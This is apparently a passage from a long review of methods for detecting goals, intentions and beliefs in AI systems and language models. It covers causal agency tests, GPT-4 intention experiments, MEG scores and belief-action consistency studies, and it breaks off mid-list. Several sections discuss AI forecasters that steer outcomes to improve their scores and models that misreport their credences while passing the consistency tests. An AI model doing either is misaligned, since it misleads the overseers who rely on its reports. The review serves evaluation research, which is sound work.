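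The experimenter can also identify the mouse's goal. If she hands out cheese regardless of the mouse's position, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The cheese has no further effects in the diagram, so it counts as the goal. She then checks that the mouse chooses its direction for the effects that direction has. If the direction no longer affected anything, the mouse should stop responding to the cheese's location as well.

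This method can still treat a forecaster as having a goal. Another of the paper's examples contains a *critic*, a component that only predicts how much reward each action will bring. The diagram includes the accuracy of these predictions as a variable, and the method classifies the critic as an agent whose goal is accuracy. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the investigator includes. Asking which outcomes a network adapts to influence is therefore more useful than asking whether it is an agent.

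The answer also depends on whether "would adapt" includes retraining. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat doesn't adapt, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and his co-authors therefore say the thermostat alone isn't an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They say the same of a network trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen. They think it is often right to include the creation process when detecting goal-directed behaviour, because simple agents get much of their direction from it.

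If the network's answers started to affect patients differently, the pretraining text would stay the same, and retraining would produce the same network, unless the text included those answers or their results. Pretraining is therefore not an agent with respect to patients. Reinforcement learning from human feedback scores the network's own answers, so a change in how raters respond does produce a different network, which makes that training process an agent with respect to ratings. Once the weights are frozen, an experimenter can convey a change to the network only through its input. The network's probabilities may then adapt, although one could reply that its policy hasn't changed, because a policy already specifies a response to every input.

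The proof that the method finds the correct diagram assumes agents maximise expected utility under every intervention. Soft maximisers and Thompson samplers don't, so the proof doesn't cover them, even though both adapt when the labels change.

### Which effects are reasons

An action has many effects, and only some of them are reasons for taking it. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) test whether an outcome was a reason by supposing that it was guaranteed to happen anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car. More exactly, an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action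 would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. If an agent has several reasons and none is sufficient alone, the intended outcomes are those in a smallest set that passes this test.

Applying this definition requires knowing the agent's beliefs and utilities, whereas a behavioural version requires only that an experimenter fix the outcome and see whether the system changes its behaviour. Ward and his co-authors prove that the two versions agree for an agent that acts optimally under every intervention and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. They apply the behavioural version to a program trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When earlier researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. A program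 trained with coins in many places changed course.

They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and his co-authors take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended him to get medical help. They also told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, and it stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana but not if he had mentioned an apple.

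In one test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added a sentence naming the explosive and saying he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. On either explanation, the added sentence changed more than the one outcome the experimenters wanted to hold fixed.

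### Outputs as evidence and outputs as interventions

Unlike a randomly drawn prescription, a doctor's prescription is evidence about her patient. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how a network trained on other people's actions can go wrong by treating its own actions as evidence in the way theirs are.

In the paper's example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. The training data come from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A network trained to predict the expert's choice gives each box a probability of 0.5. Suppose software draws box 1 from this distribution. In the data, the prize was in box 1 whenever the expert opened it, so the network now predicts with certainty that box 1 contains the prize, although the correct probability is still 0.5. It would make the same mistake after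 drawing box 2.

To avoid this mistake, the network must treat its own action as an *intervention*, something imposed from outside the process that produced the data. Bayes' rule normally multiplies the credence in each hypothesis by the probability of the action and by the probability of its result. For an intervention, the probability of the action is left out. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) had already proposed this.

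The difference can be large in a bandit problem with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. At the start, each lever has a 0.2 chance of being the best. If a system pulls lever 3 and counts its own pull as evidence, its credence in lever 3 rises to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08) = 0.6 before it has seen any result. If the lever then pays nothing, the credence falls only to 0.33, so the system is more confident in lever 3 after a failure than it was before pulling. After the same failure, a system that treats the pull as an intervention lowers its credence from 0.2 to 0.08. Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 rounds. The version that counted its actions as evidence mostly pulled a wrong lever in two of its runs, while the other version had found the best lever by the end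 of all three runs.

The corrected procedure is a form of Thompson sampling, since it amounts to drawing a hypothesis and doing what the expert would do if that hypothesis were true. The two versions agree if whoever chose the recorded actions knew no more than what was in the record. This is the compliance condition in the theorem by Lee and colleagues.

An experimenter could try this on the clinical note by letting software draw A, adding it to the text and asking the network how likely infection X is. If the figure stays at 0.7, the network is treating A as an intervention, and if it rises, as a doctor's prescription. Neither result settles whether the network has a goal. An agent with a goal could also mistake its own action for a doctor's prescription, and Ortega and his co-authors describe how to train a pure imitator to avoid that mistake. The imitator picks its own action, and training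 then penalises it according to the probability it gave to what the expert would have done at that point. The rise may also be too small to detect if the note is detailed enough to reveal the infection regardless of who wrote the prescription.

### Answers that affect later predictions

porby looks for influence on the system's own later task. He calls a system *instrumental* to the degree that it takes steps it doesn't value in themselves to achieve something later. For a predictor, this means asking whether it ever produces an output because that output makes a later prediction easier.

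Suppose that 70% of notes continue with A, after which the doctor writes one of eight equally likely dosing schedules, and that the rest continue with B, after which there is only one possible schedule. The average penalty for predicting the schedule is log 8, or 2.08, after A and zero after B, so an instrumental system whose goal was to make its predictions easy would favour B. An experimenter could vary the number of schedules that can follow A while keeping the 70% fixed. A forecaster would still give A a probability of 0.7, whereas the instrumental system would give A less probability as the number of schedules grew.

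Pretraining does little to make a network choose outputs for what they bring about, since its outputs can't change the text it is predicting. porby writes that he has never seen a pure predictor visibly do it. He doesn't count a network that takes later words into account to predict the next one, since most good predictors have to. But if engineers have a critic grade a whole passage and credit the grade to its early words, those words become partly instrumental. Long tasks with a reward only at the end allow the most instrumental steps.

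Once people use a predictor, its forecasts can also change the events they describe. Suppose a hospital publishes a forecast that its doctors will prescribe A with probability *p*, and some doctors follow it, so the actual probability becomes 0.35 + 0.5*p*. The only forecast that matches the resulting probability is 0.7. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a forecast a *fixed point*, because it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after publication. They show that the forecast with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point. In the hospital example, a forecast of 0.7 has an average logarithmic penalty of 0.61. A forecast of 0.9 raises the actual probability to only 0.8, but its average penalty is lower, at 0.54, because the doctors have become more predictable.

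A score that normally rewards honesty can reward steering the outcome when the forecast influences it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if there are two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a score can be designed whose best forecast is arbitrarily close to a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still accurate after it has had its effect. With more than two outcomes this is impossible. The result matters for language models, which choose among thousands of possible words, but only if training scores their predictions after they have had an effect.

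The hospital example also shows that an honest forecaster may change its answer when the effects of that answer change. If doctors who see no forecast prescribe A 60% of the time, an honest forecaster gives 0.6 when the forecast will stay secret and 0.7 when the hospital will publish it. A forecaster that steers for a better score gives 0.9. Distinguishing them requires comparing each forecast with what happens after publication. Even that fails if the doctors copy the forecast exactly, because every forecast then comes true.

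### Whose goals the tests detect

The forecaster in the table predicted which drug would cure the patient, whereas a pretrained network predicts text written by people who have goals. If a prompt says the pharmacy has swapped the labels, a doctor who knows this will write "B" when she wants her patient to get drug A. A network that predicts her well will answer A with probability 0.3, as the soft maximiser and the Thompson sampler do. It will also avoid B if the prompt says B would harm the patient. A network that only predicts competent, caring doctors can therefore pass all of these tests for caring about patients.

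The GPT-4 results have the same explanation. A sensible adviser writes something different once an ambulance is on its way, and someone playing a word game stops hinting when the other player says the word. The experiments may have found real intentions that belong to a simulated character. Ward and his co-authors argue that GPT-4 adapts well enough across many tasks for their theorem to hold approximately. But a model that predicts adaptable people well will also adapt, so this doesn't show whether the intentions are GPT-4's or the character's.

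Offering the payoff to the model itself doesn't help, because the network can predict how a character would respond to the same offer. All tests that state new payoffs in a prompt have this weakness. Changing the real consequences without mentioning them doesn't help either, because a frozen network receives the same input and so gives the same probabilities, whatever its goals.

A better test gives the network information that the character lacks. Suppose the doctor wrote her note on Monday, and a header added later records that the pharmacy swapped its labels on Tuesday and will dispense whatever label the network now writes. The doctor couldn't have known this, so a faithful predictor of her note stays at 0.7, while a system that seeks a cure moves to 0.3. A second version, in which the swap happens on Sunday and the doctor knows about it, checks whether the network can account for the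 swap. The test can still mislead if the network treats the information in the header as something the doctor knew, or if the header makes it predict a different author, such as a pharmacist correcting the note.

The experimenter can also change the character and keep the consequences the same. She might present the case as a doctor's note, a poisoner's diary and a computer's table of past prescriptions. If the preference for a cure appears in the note, reverses in the diary and is absent from the table, it comes from the characters. If the network favours the same outcome in all three, the characters are a poor explanation for the preference. This directly tests for the unconditional preferences that porby's definition of goal agnosticism rules out.

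Another approach is to look for situations where the character would make a mistake. A network that imitates chess grandmasters should reproduce their errors, while a program trained to win should avoid them. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a related difference called *predictor-policy incoherence*. Suppose sacrificing a queen is the best move in a position, but most of the recorded players who tried it were weak and lost. A network asked to continue a winning game will treat the sacrifice as a sign of losing and avoid it, whereas a system that plans to win will play it. This distinguishes planning from predicting typical players, but a prompt may lead the network to predict an unusually strong player.

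Varying the dosing schedules avoids the problem most cleanly, if someone has counted how often real notes continue with A. The count already reflects the goals of the doctors who wrote those notes, so their goals can't explain why a network's probabilities differ from it. If the difference grows as the later text becomes harder to predict, that is evidence of a goal in the network itself. But ordinary errors may follow a similar pattern, and detecting a small bias would take many notes. Such counts also exist only for common situations, and the dangerous ones may be rare.

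The distinction between a network and its characters may matter less for assistants, because companies train them to write as one character in nearly every conversation. If an assistant pursues the same outcome in every conversation, its users face the same risk whether the goal belongs to the network or to the character. The distinction matters again when a prompt makes the network write as someone else, because a goal that belongs only to the assistant character should then disappear.

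## Scoring how well a goal explains a policy

Changing the consequences of an answer can show that a system adapts, but not how much of its behaviour a goal explains. Attempts to measure this start from Dennett's intentional stance. Dennett thinks we are justified in treating a system as though it had beliefs and goals when this helps us predict what it will do. On this view, a system has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal predicts its behaviour.

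*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goal-based and mechanical explanations of some example systems. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are the better tool. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary weights, but "it wants to win" describes its play in a few words.

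Every system fits some combination of beliefs and a goal, so a good fit alone means little. A useful score has to compare the goal's predictions with those of a model that includes no goal.

### Prediction compared with chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses random guessing as the rival explanation. In its example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1, and missing it has a utility of −1.

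A clumsy mouse may want cheese as much as an agile one, so the goal has to make a prediction for every level of skill. For each expected utility that some policy could achieve, MacDermott and his co-authors take the policy with the highest entropy among those that achieve it. This policy assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does. In a single decision, these policies are the soft maximisers for the utility:

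*q(a)* = exp(*β* *u(a)*) / *Z*,

where *u(a)* is the action's expected utility and *β*, the *rationality parameter*, is one divided by the temperature. A *β* of zero gives a random choice, and a negative *β* favours the worse action.

The *maximum entropy goal-directedness* of a policy *p*, or MEG, is the highest value that any *β* gives to

Σ *p(a)* log *q(a)* − log(1/*k*),

where *k* is the number of actions. The first term measures how well the goal predicts the policy, and the second is what random guessing would achieve. With several inputs we average over them, and with several decisions we add up the terms.

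The best *β* for the mouse is log 2, which makes the odds of moving towards the cheese exp(2 log 2), or four to one. The prediction then matches the mouse's policy exactly. The prediction's average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two actions.

Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because halving *β* gives the same policy. The score is zero if the system's actions can't affect the utility. But a mouse that runs *away* from the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19, since *β* = −log 2 predicts it just as well. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the performance is to be an accident, and a mouse that consistently misses the cheese isn't doing so by accident. They note that policies that do worse than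 chance could be given a negative score instead.

If nobody knows the goal, the analyst can specify a set of candidate utility functions, and MEG takes the highest score among them. MacDermott and his co-authors tested MEG with known and unknown goals on a small grid where an agent has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent act at random more often, both scores fell towards zero. When they enlarged the target area to make the goal easier, the score for the true goal fell even though the agent still acted optimally. Many policies reach an easy target, so reaching it is weak evidence that the agent was trying to. The score for an unknown goal stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, which a narrower goal predicted well.

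The analyst must be able to run other policies in the same environment, since recordings of one policy aren't enough. She must also choose in advance which outcomes the candidate utilities may depend on. The score may be misleadingly low if she leaves out the outcome the system actually pursues. If she includes the system's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model on the text it outputs.

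### The same score for a forecaster and a maximiser

Suppose the candidate goal for the network reading the clinical note is to write "A". For any pair of probabilities, some *β* reproduces it exactly, so the prediction is perfect and the score is 0.69 − 0.61 = 0.08. On a single input, the score only measures how far the distribution is from even. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time also scores 0.08, so this goal is as empty as before.

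The score becomes informative when the inputs vary and the goal concerns something other than the output. Suppose half of all notes indicate a 0.7 probability of infection X, and the other half indicate a 0.7 probability of infection Y. As before, drug A cures only X, drug B cures only Y, and a nurse gives whichever drug the network names. The candidate goal is now to cure the patient. A network that names the likelier drug 70% of the time cures 58% of patients and again scores 0.08. The coin names A 70% of the time for both kinds of note, so it cures 50% of patients, the same as random guessing, and scores zero.

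MEG can therefore reject an empty goal, but it can't distinguish a forecaster from a soft maximiser. Since log *q(a)* is *β* *u(a)* − log *Z*, a policy for a single decision affects the score only through its expected utility. Suppose the second half of the notes indicate Y with probability 0.9 instead. A forecaster that matches the probabilities names A on 70% of the first notes and B on 90% of the second. A soft maximiser with *β* = 2.53 names A 73% of the time and B 88% of the time. Both cure 70% of patients overall, so both score 0.22, although only the soft maximiser picks its answers for their effects. A Thompson sampler would have the same policy and score as the forecaster.

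If nobody acted on the answers, all three would score zero for cures. So the score depends on how people use the output as well as on the network.

### Prediction compared with a mechanism

Orseau and colleagues use a mechanical description as the rival. A *device* description gives a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs. An *agent* description gives a utility function and an error rate, so that the system takes the best action except for some fraction of the time, when it takes another at random. The observer starts with even odds between device and agent, and divides each half among many particular rules or goals. Bayes' rule then gives

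*P*(agent) = *G* / (*G* + *D*),

where *G* is the average probability that the agent descriptions gave to the observed behaviour, and *D* is the same average for the devices.

One test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal could be any one of the balloons, while a device could react only to the square in front of it and its own last move. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent was below one in 100 million. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. It still counted as an agent after taking 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach. A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps was judged a device with probability 0.92, but only because the device descriptions predicted its moves less badly than the agent descriptions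 did. Giving each move a probability of 1/4 would have predicted them better than either.

On a single clinical note, the method never moves from even odds between a device and an agent. Suppose seven out of ten answers are A. If a device names A with an unknown probability, and every value of that probability is equally likely at first, the probability of that exact series is 1/1320. It is also 1/1320 if an agent wants to name A and errs at an unknown rate. The two hypotheses are mathematically identical, so more draws wouldn't help.

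More kinds of note help distinguish an agent that seeks cures from a device that treats each kind separately. Suppose there are ten kinds, and the network answers each kind ten times, naming the drug more likely to cure in seven of those ten answers. The device model needs ten unknown probabilities, but the agent model needs only one error rate. The odds are now about 5,400 to 1 in favour of an agent.

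That result depends on leaving a simple device off the list: a forecaster that names the drug doctors usually prescribe for such a note, with some fixed error rate. If doctors usually prescribe the likelier cure, this forecaster predicts the answers as well as the goal does. Giving it half of the prior probability assigned to devices reduces the odds in favor of the goal from 5,400:1 to about 2:1.

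Orseau and his co-authors accept that the probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge. They also consider counting every possible computer program as a device, with shorter programs more probable. But a program can contain a general planner, so describing an agent as a device adds only the fixed length of that planner to the description. If the prior also penalises slow programs but ignores the time agents spend planning, almost everything may look like an agent. They suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily to compensate.

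Both methods address the objection that every system maximises something, because they credit a goal only when it predicts behaviour better than an alternative does. But the alternatives are random guessing and whichever devices the observer thought to include. For a language model, the important alternative is a good predictor of people who have goals, which neither method automatically includes.

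### Beliefs revealed by many goals

An experimenter who sets the goals herself can use a system's choices to learn about its beliefs instead. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that one can extract a model of the environment from the policy of any agent that is good enough at pursuing many different goals. The agent takes a goal and everything that has happened so far as input, and returns an action. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can see. Each action leads from one state to the next with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

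Suppose an agent runs a clinic where drug A cures each patient with probability 0.7. The experimenter tells it to achieve either of two things:

- treat ten patients with A and see at most *r* recoveries, after first pressing a left-hand button;
- treat ten patients with A and see more than *r* recoveries, after first pressing a right-hand button.

The experimenter raises *r* from 0 to 10 and notes where the agent switches buttons. When *r* is 6, the probability of more than six recoveries is 0.65, so a perfect agent presses the right-hand button. When *r* is 7, the probability of at most seven recoveries is 0.62, so it presses the left-hand one. The switch comes at the median number of recoveries, 7, so she estimates the cure rate as 7/10. By repeating this for every state, action and result, she reconstructs the whole model without looking inside the agent.

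Real agents make mistakes. Let *δ* be the largest failure rate relative to the best possible agent, so that an agent with *δ* = 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent would. Let *n* be the largest number of stages in a goal for which this holds. If the true probability is *P*, the estimate is wrong by at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

For *P* = 0.7, *δ* = 0.1 and goals with 201 stages, the error is at most 0.048. Even an agent that fails most of the time must encode an accurate model if it maintains its success rate on long enough goals. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate results need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

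A simplified procedure was also tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

The theorem shows that the policy contains the true probabilities, but not that the agent consults them when it plans. Richens and his co-authors add a version that is closer to describing belief. If the agent is competent by the standards of its own model of the world, the same procedure recovers that model, even where the model is wrong. Anna and Ben chose alike because differences in their utilities cancelled differences in their credences. That can't happen here, because the experimenter decides what counts as success, so there is no unknown utility as long as the agent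 is pursuing the goal she gave it.

The original theorem allows chance in the environment but requires an agent that never randomises. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that do. The extension requires *δ* to be below 1/2, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two buttons would always do at least half as well as the best agent, and nothing could be learned from its choices. The error bound is also somewhat looser, rising from 0.048 to 0.074 in the example with 201 stages.

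Cifuentes also proves the result for agents that can't fully see the state they are in, even if every state looks the same. The goals refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it. There is also no deadline, so after the first button press, moving at random does as well as any plan. The agent only needs to know which of the two outcomes is more likely. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the true probabilities at all.

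A further improvement uses simpler choices. Suppose a perfect agent at the clinic must aim for either three recoveries in a row or a single failure. It chooses the recoveries, since their probability is 0.343 and the failure's is 0.3. If it must instead choose between four recoveries in a row and a single failure, it chooses the failure, since the probability of four recoveries is only 0.240. These two choices are enough to place the cure rate between about 0.68 and 0.72.

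This procedure doesn't work on one fixed output distribution, because the experimenter infers a belief from the point at which changing the goal changes the choice. The 0.7 and 0.3 come from a single input that contains no goal to change. If a pretrained network continued the note the same way whatever goal she set, it would fail at most of the goals, and the theorem wouldn't cover it. An assistant that follows instructions takes goals as inputs. If it could pursue enough of them over many steps, its choices would encode a model of the environment it acted in. But its success wouldn't show that it had a goal of its own, because the experimenter supplies every goal in the procedure.

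### Behaviour in a new environment

A good explanation of a policy should also predict what the system will do in new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out the limits of such predictions under generous assumptions. They assume that the observer knows the system's utility function and that the system maximises expected utility according to its own causal model of the world. They also assume that the system is *grounded*, meaning it has correct beliefs about the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer has watched it.

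In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. The first works for 40% of patients and the second for 60%. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take another drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to a level that only 40% of the original patients had. The original data don't show how the treatments would have worked for the other 60% at that level. One causal model that fits the data gives success rates of 20% and 80% under the new conditions, and another gives 80% and 40%. The AI may have learned either model. Its preference for the second treatment, measured as the difference between the success rates it expects, could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

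Observing the system in several environments narrows the range and sometimes lets the observer rule out a decision. But if the system learns only that something about certain variables has changed, not how, the observer cannot use any behaviour from the old environment to rule out any decision in the new one.

These limits apply even when the observer is certain of the goal. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned a *proxy*, such as its own idea of a patient's health in place of the measurement its designers chose. If the AI's idea agrees with the measurement at least 90% of the time when the measurement indicates health, the range for the AI's preference widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the measurement, the range is −1 to 1, which rules out no value. A MEG score has a similar weakness because it describes how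 well a goal predicts behaviour in the conditions tested. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those in causal definitions of agency might separate true goals from ones that merely happened to fit.

### Inability and unwillingness

A system may get a low score because it doesn't pursue a goal or because it is bad at achieving it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate these explanations by defining goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its capabilities toward a goal. The tasks require a model to combine several capabilities, and the score accounts for how capable the model is.

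In the clinical notes example, suppose separate tests show that a network can identify the likelier infection, and that it could cure 70% of patients by always naming the matching drug. If it cures 58%, and random choice would cure 50%, a simple adjusted score would be (58 − 50)/(70 − 50) = 0.4, meaning the network uses 40% of the advantage its knowledge gives it over random choice. A second network that also cures 58%, but whose knowledge doesn't allow it to cure more, would score 1.

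In four main tasks, most of the models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed by this standard. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. A low score can also have different causes. The first network in the illustration may lose its advantage only because an operator set the software to draw answers at random, or because it is pursuing something other than cures. A high score shows that a model works hard at its task, but a faithful imitation of a diligent person would do that too.

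*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same concern, that consistent failure may reflect a lack of capability, and so begins with standard capability tests. It then changes the agent's environment in controlled ways. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks that required it to reach one goal on the way to another. Harder tasks and irrelevant features that looked like goals both affected its behaviour. The effect of the irrelevant features is stronger evidence against a firmly held goal, because any agent can fail a hard task, but an agent that knows its goal should not be affected by features that only resemble it.

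## Experiments that ask language models for probabilities and decisions

A language model can state a probability as well as make a choice. An experimenter can describe a patient and ask for the probability that he has infection X, then give the same description in a fresh conversation and ask which drug to prescribe. After doing this for many patients, she can check whether a single credence for each patient could explain both sets of answers, without having to trust either.

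Experimenters have to ask for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, because a model that has just written "70%" can read that number and pick a drug to match. Asking people for their beliefs can also change what they do next, and an experimenter can't make them forget the question.

### Bets against stated confidence

A bet is the most direct way to compare a belief with an action. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) measured the confidence of seven models from 2024 and 2025 on 366 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. They asked each model to write down a probability. They also asked it to answer T or F, and recorded the probability it gave to T as a share of the total for both letters. Then they showed the model a market price for the same event, had it bet up to $100, and told it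 to maximise either its expected money or the expected logarithm of its money.

Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens costs *m*, and the bettor's credence *p* is higher than *m*. If told to maximise expected money, he should stake everything on the event. If told to maximise the expected logarithm of his money, he should stake a fraction (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) of it, which is 40% for a credence of 0.7 and a price of 0.5.

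The models bet on the side favoured by their own confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against it in a majority of cases. Each model mostly chose the same side under both instructions, so the bets weren't random. Arithmetic wasn't the main problem either, because every model except Gemma 2 always took the favourable side when Pal and colleagues offered bets on a fair coin at prices of 0.25 and 0.75.

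The market price complicates this result because, in the paper's sample prompts, the request for a bet includes the price and the request for a belief doesn't, and a price is evidence. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 who learns that the market price is 0.5 might sensibly move to 0.55, which cuts the best logarithmic bet from $40 to $10. This would explain bets of the wrong size better than bets on the wrong side, since a credence that moves towards the price doesn't normally cross it. But once the credence is close to the price, small variations between answers can put it on the other side. The sample prompt also illustrates the betting formula only with a bet on "Yes", which may have biased some answers.

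The comparison also assumes that the model's choices follow the utility function in its instructions. A model whose choices reflected an aversion to large bets, or a preference for backing the favourite, would look inconsistent even if its credences never changed.

### Two conditions on a stated probability

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, drop that assumption and let the model value the results however it likes. Let *x* be the description of a patient, *θ* the outcome (1 if he has the disease and 0 if not), and *p* the probability of disease that the model states. The agent they have in mind chooses the probability *q(a)* of each action to maximise

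Σ *q(a)* *v(a)* − *C(q)*,

where *v(a)* is the expected utility of action *a* under the agent's credences, and *C* is a penalty that makes some mixtures of actions more costly than others. *C* can be any strictly convex function, meaning one that curves upwards everywhere. If it is the entropy with its sign reversed, the agent is a soft maximiser, and if it is the divergence from a reference distribution, the agent resembles a model trained on human ratings.

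Suppose the stated probability is such an agent's real credence. Two things then follow, whatever its utilities. The first is *sufficiency*:

Pr(*a* | *p*, *θ*) = Pr(*a* | *p*).

The test requires that the model's action give no further information about the outcome once its stated probability is known. For example, a model might state a 0.7 probability of disease for each of 100 patients, 70 of whom have it. If the model treats 60 of the patients, about 42 of those 60 should be ill, the same proportion as in the whole group. If 50 of them are ill, the model's choices have picked out the sick patients better than its stated probability did. The stated probability needn't be accurate. If only 50 of the 100 patients were ill, about 30 of the 60 treated patients should be ill.

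The second condition is *monotonicity*. As the stated probability of disease *p* rises, choices must shift towards actions that are relatively better for the sick. Let *d(a)* be the utility of action *a* if the patient is ill minus its utility if he is well, and let *q(a)* be the probability of choosing *a*. Then Σ *q(a)* *d(a)* must never fall as *p* rises, and it must rise whenever the choice probabilities change. The experimenter doesn't know *d*, so she searches for values that satisfy the condition.

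Yamin and colleagues prove that sufficiency and monotonicity are the only conditions to test. If both hold, the data exactly match the behavior of an agent whose credence is the stated probability, for some utility function and some convex, though perhaps not strictly convex, penalty. An experimenter who sees only stated probabilities, actions and outcomes in one task, and doesn't know the utilities, then can't rule out that the model is such an agent. She hasn't confirmed that it is one either, because a model that deliberately misreports its credences could also meet both conditions.

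Even quite crude misreporting could leave the results unchanged. With two possible outcomes, both conditions depend only on how the stated probabilities group and rank the patients. A model that always reported the square of its credence, writing 0.49 instead of 0.7, would therefore pass or fail exactly as one that reported its credence accurately would.

The conditions don't distinguish the three readings of the clinical note either. If a cure is worth 1 and the penalty is half the sum of the squared choice probabilities, the best policy is to name each drug with the probability that it cures. A forecaster that samples its answers, a Thompson sampler and the soft maximiser therefore all satisfy the conditions.

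### Small failures in medical decisions

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to four diagnoses: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. They used real records for the first two and a specialist's probability model for the others. For each diagnosis, they took 200 cases and repeated the questions five times. The models were GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

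A statistical test rejected sufficiency in all 16 pairs of model and diagnosis. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers predicted the true outcome from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the action together. They also measured monotonicity by sorting the stated probabilities into five groups and finding the smallest step up between neighbouring groups, under the most favourable utilities. This margin ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means monotonicity is violated.

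| Model | Average reduction in squared error from adding the action | Average monotonicity margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 |

The reduction in error was clearly above zero in only half of the 16 pairs. It was largest for heart disease, at 16% on average, and smallest for fever, at 2%. Monotonicity held strictly in nine pairs. Six more fitted a weaker version, in which choices may stay the same but never move the wrong way. The only violation was by Llama on fever, with a margin of −0.011.

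A failure of sufficiency suggests that a model has information it doesn't report, but a model can also fail the test because it reports its credences honestly but imprecisely. When the researchers repeated a question word for word, the stated probability varied with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Suppose a model's credences for two patients are 0.8 and 0.6, and it happens to write 0.7 for both. If it treats only the first patient, its choice reflects a difference that the stated probabilities don't show. Rounding to the nearest ten per cent can also hide differences between credences.

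Another problem with Llama's stated probabilities was that they shifted by a root mean square of 0.22 when it was told that squared error would determine its score. That is more than twice the variation from repetition. Telling the other models the same thing made no such difference.

Stated probabilities can also conflict with one another. A patient's probability of heart disease should equal the average of the probabilities for each age group, weighted by the patient's probability of being in that group. All the models broke this rule by more than a simple statistical model did, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't reliably follow it more closely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that coherence comes in degrees and that people aren't perfectly coherent either. An agent can act steadily on credences that break some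 laws of probability.

### One number behind sixteen answers

If every answer is an imprecise reading of a credence, it makes sense to combine many of them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 different questions about each case to nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease;
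- whether a certain player is the werewolf in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and persuasion;
- which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher average result.

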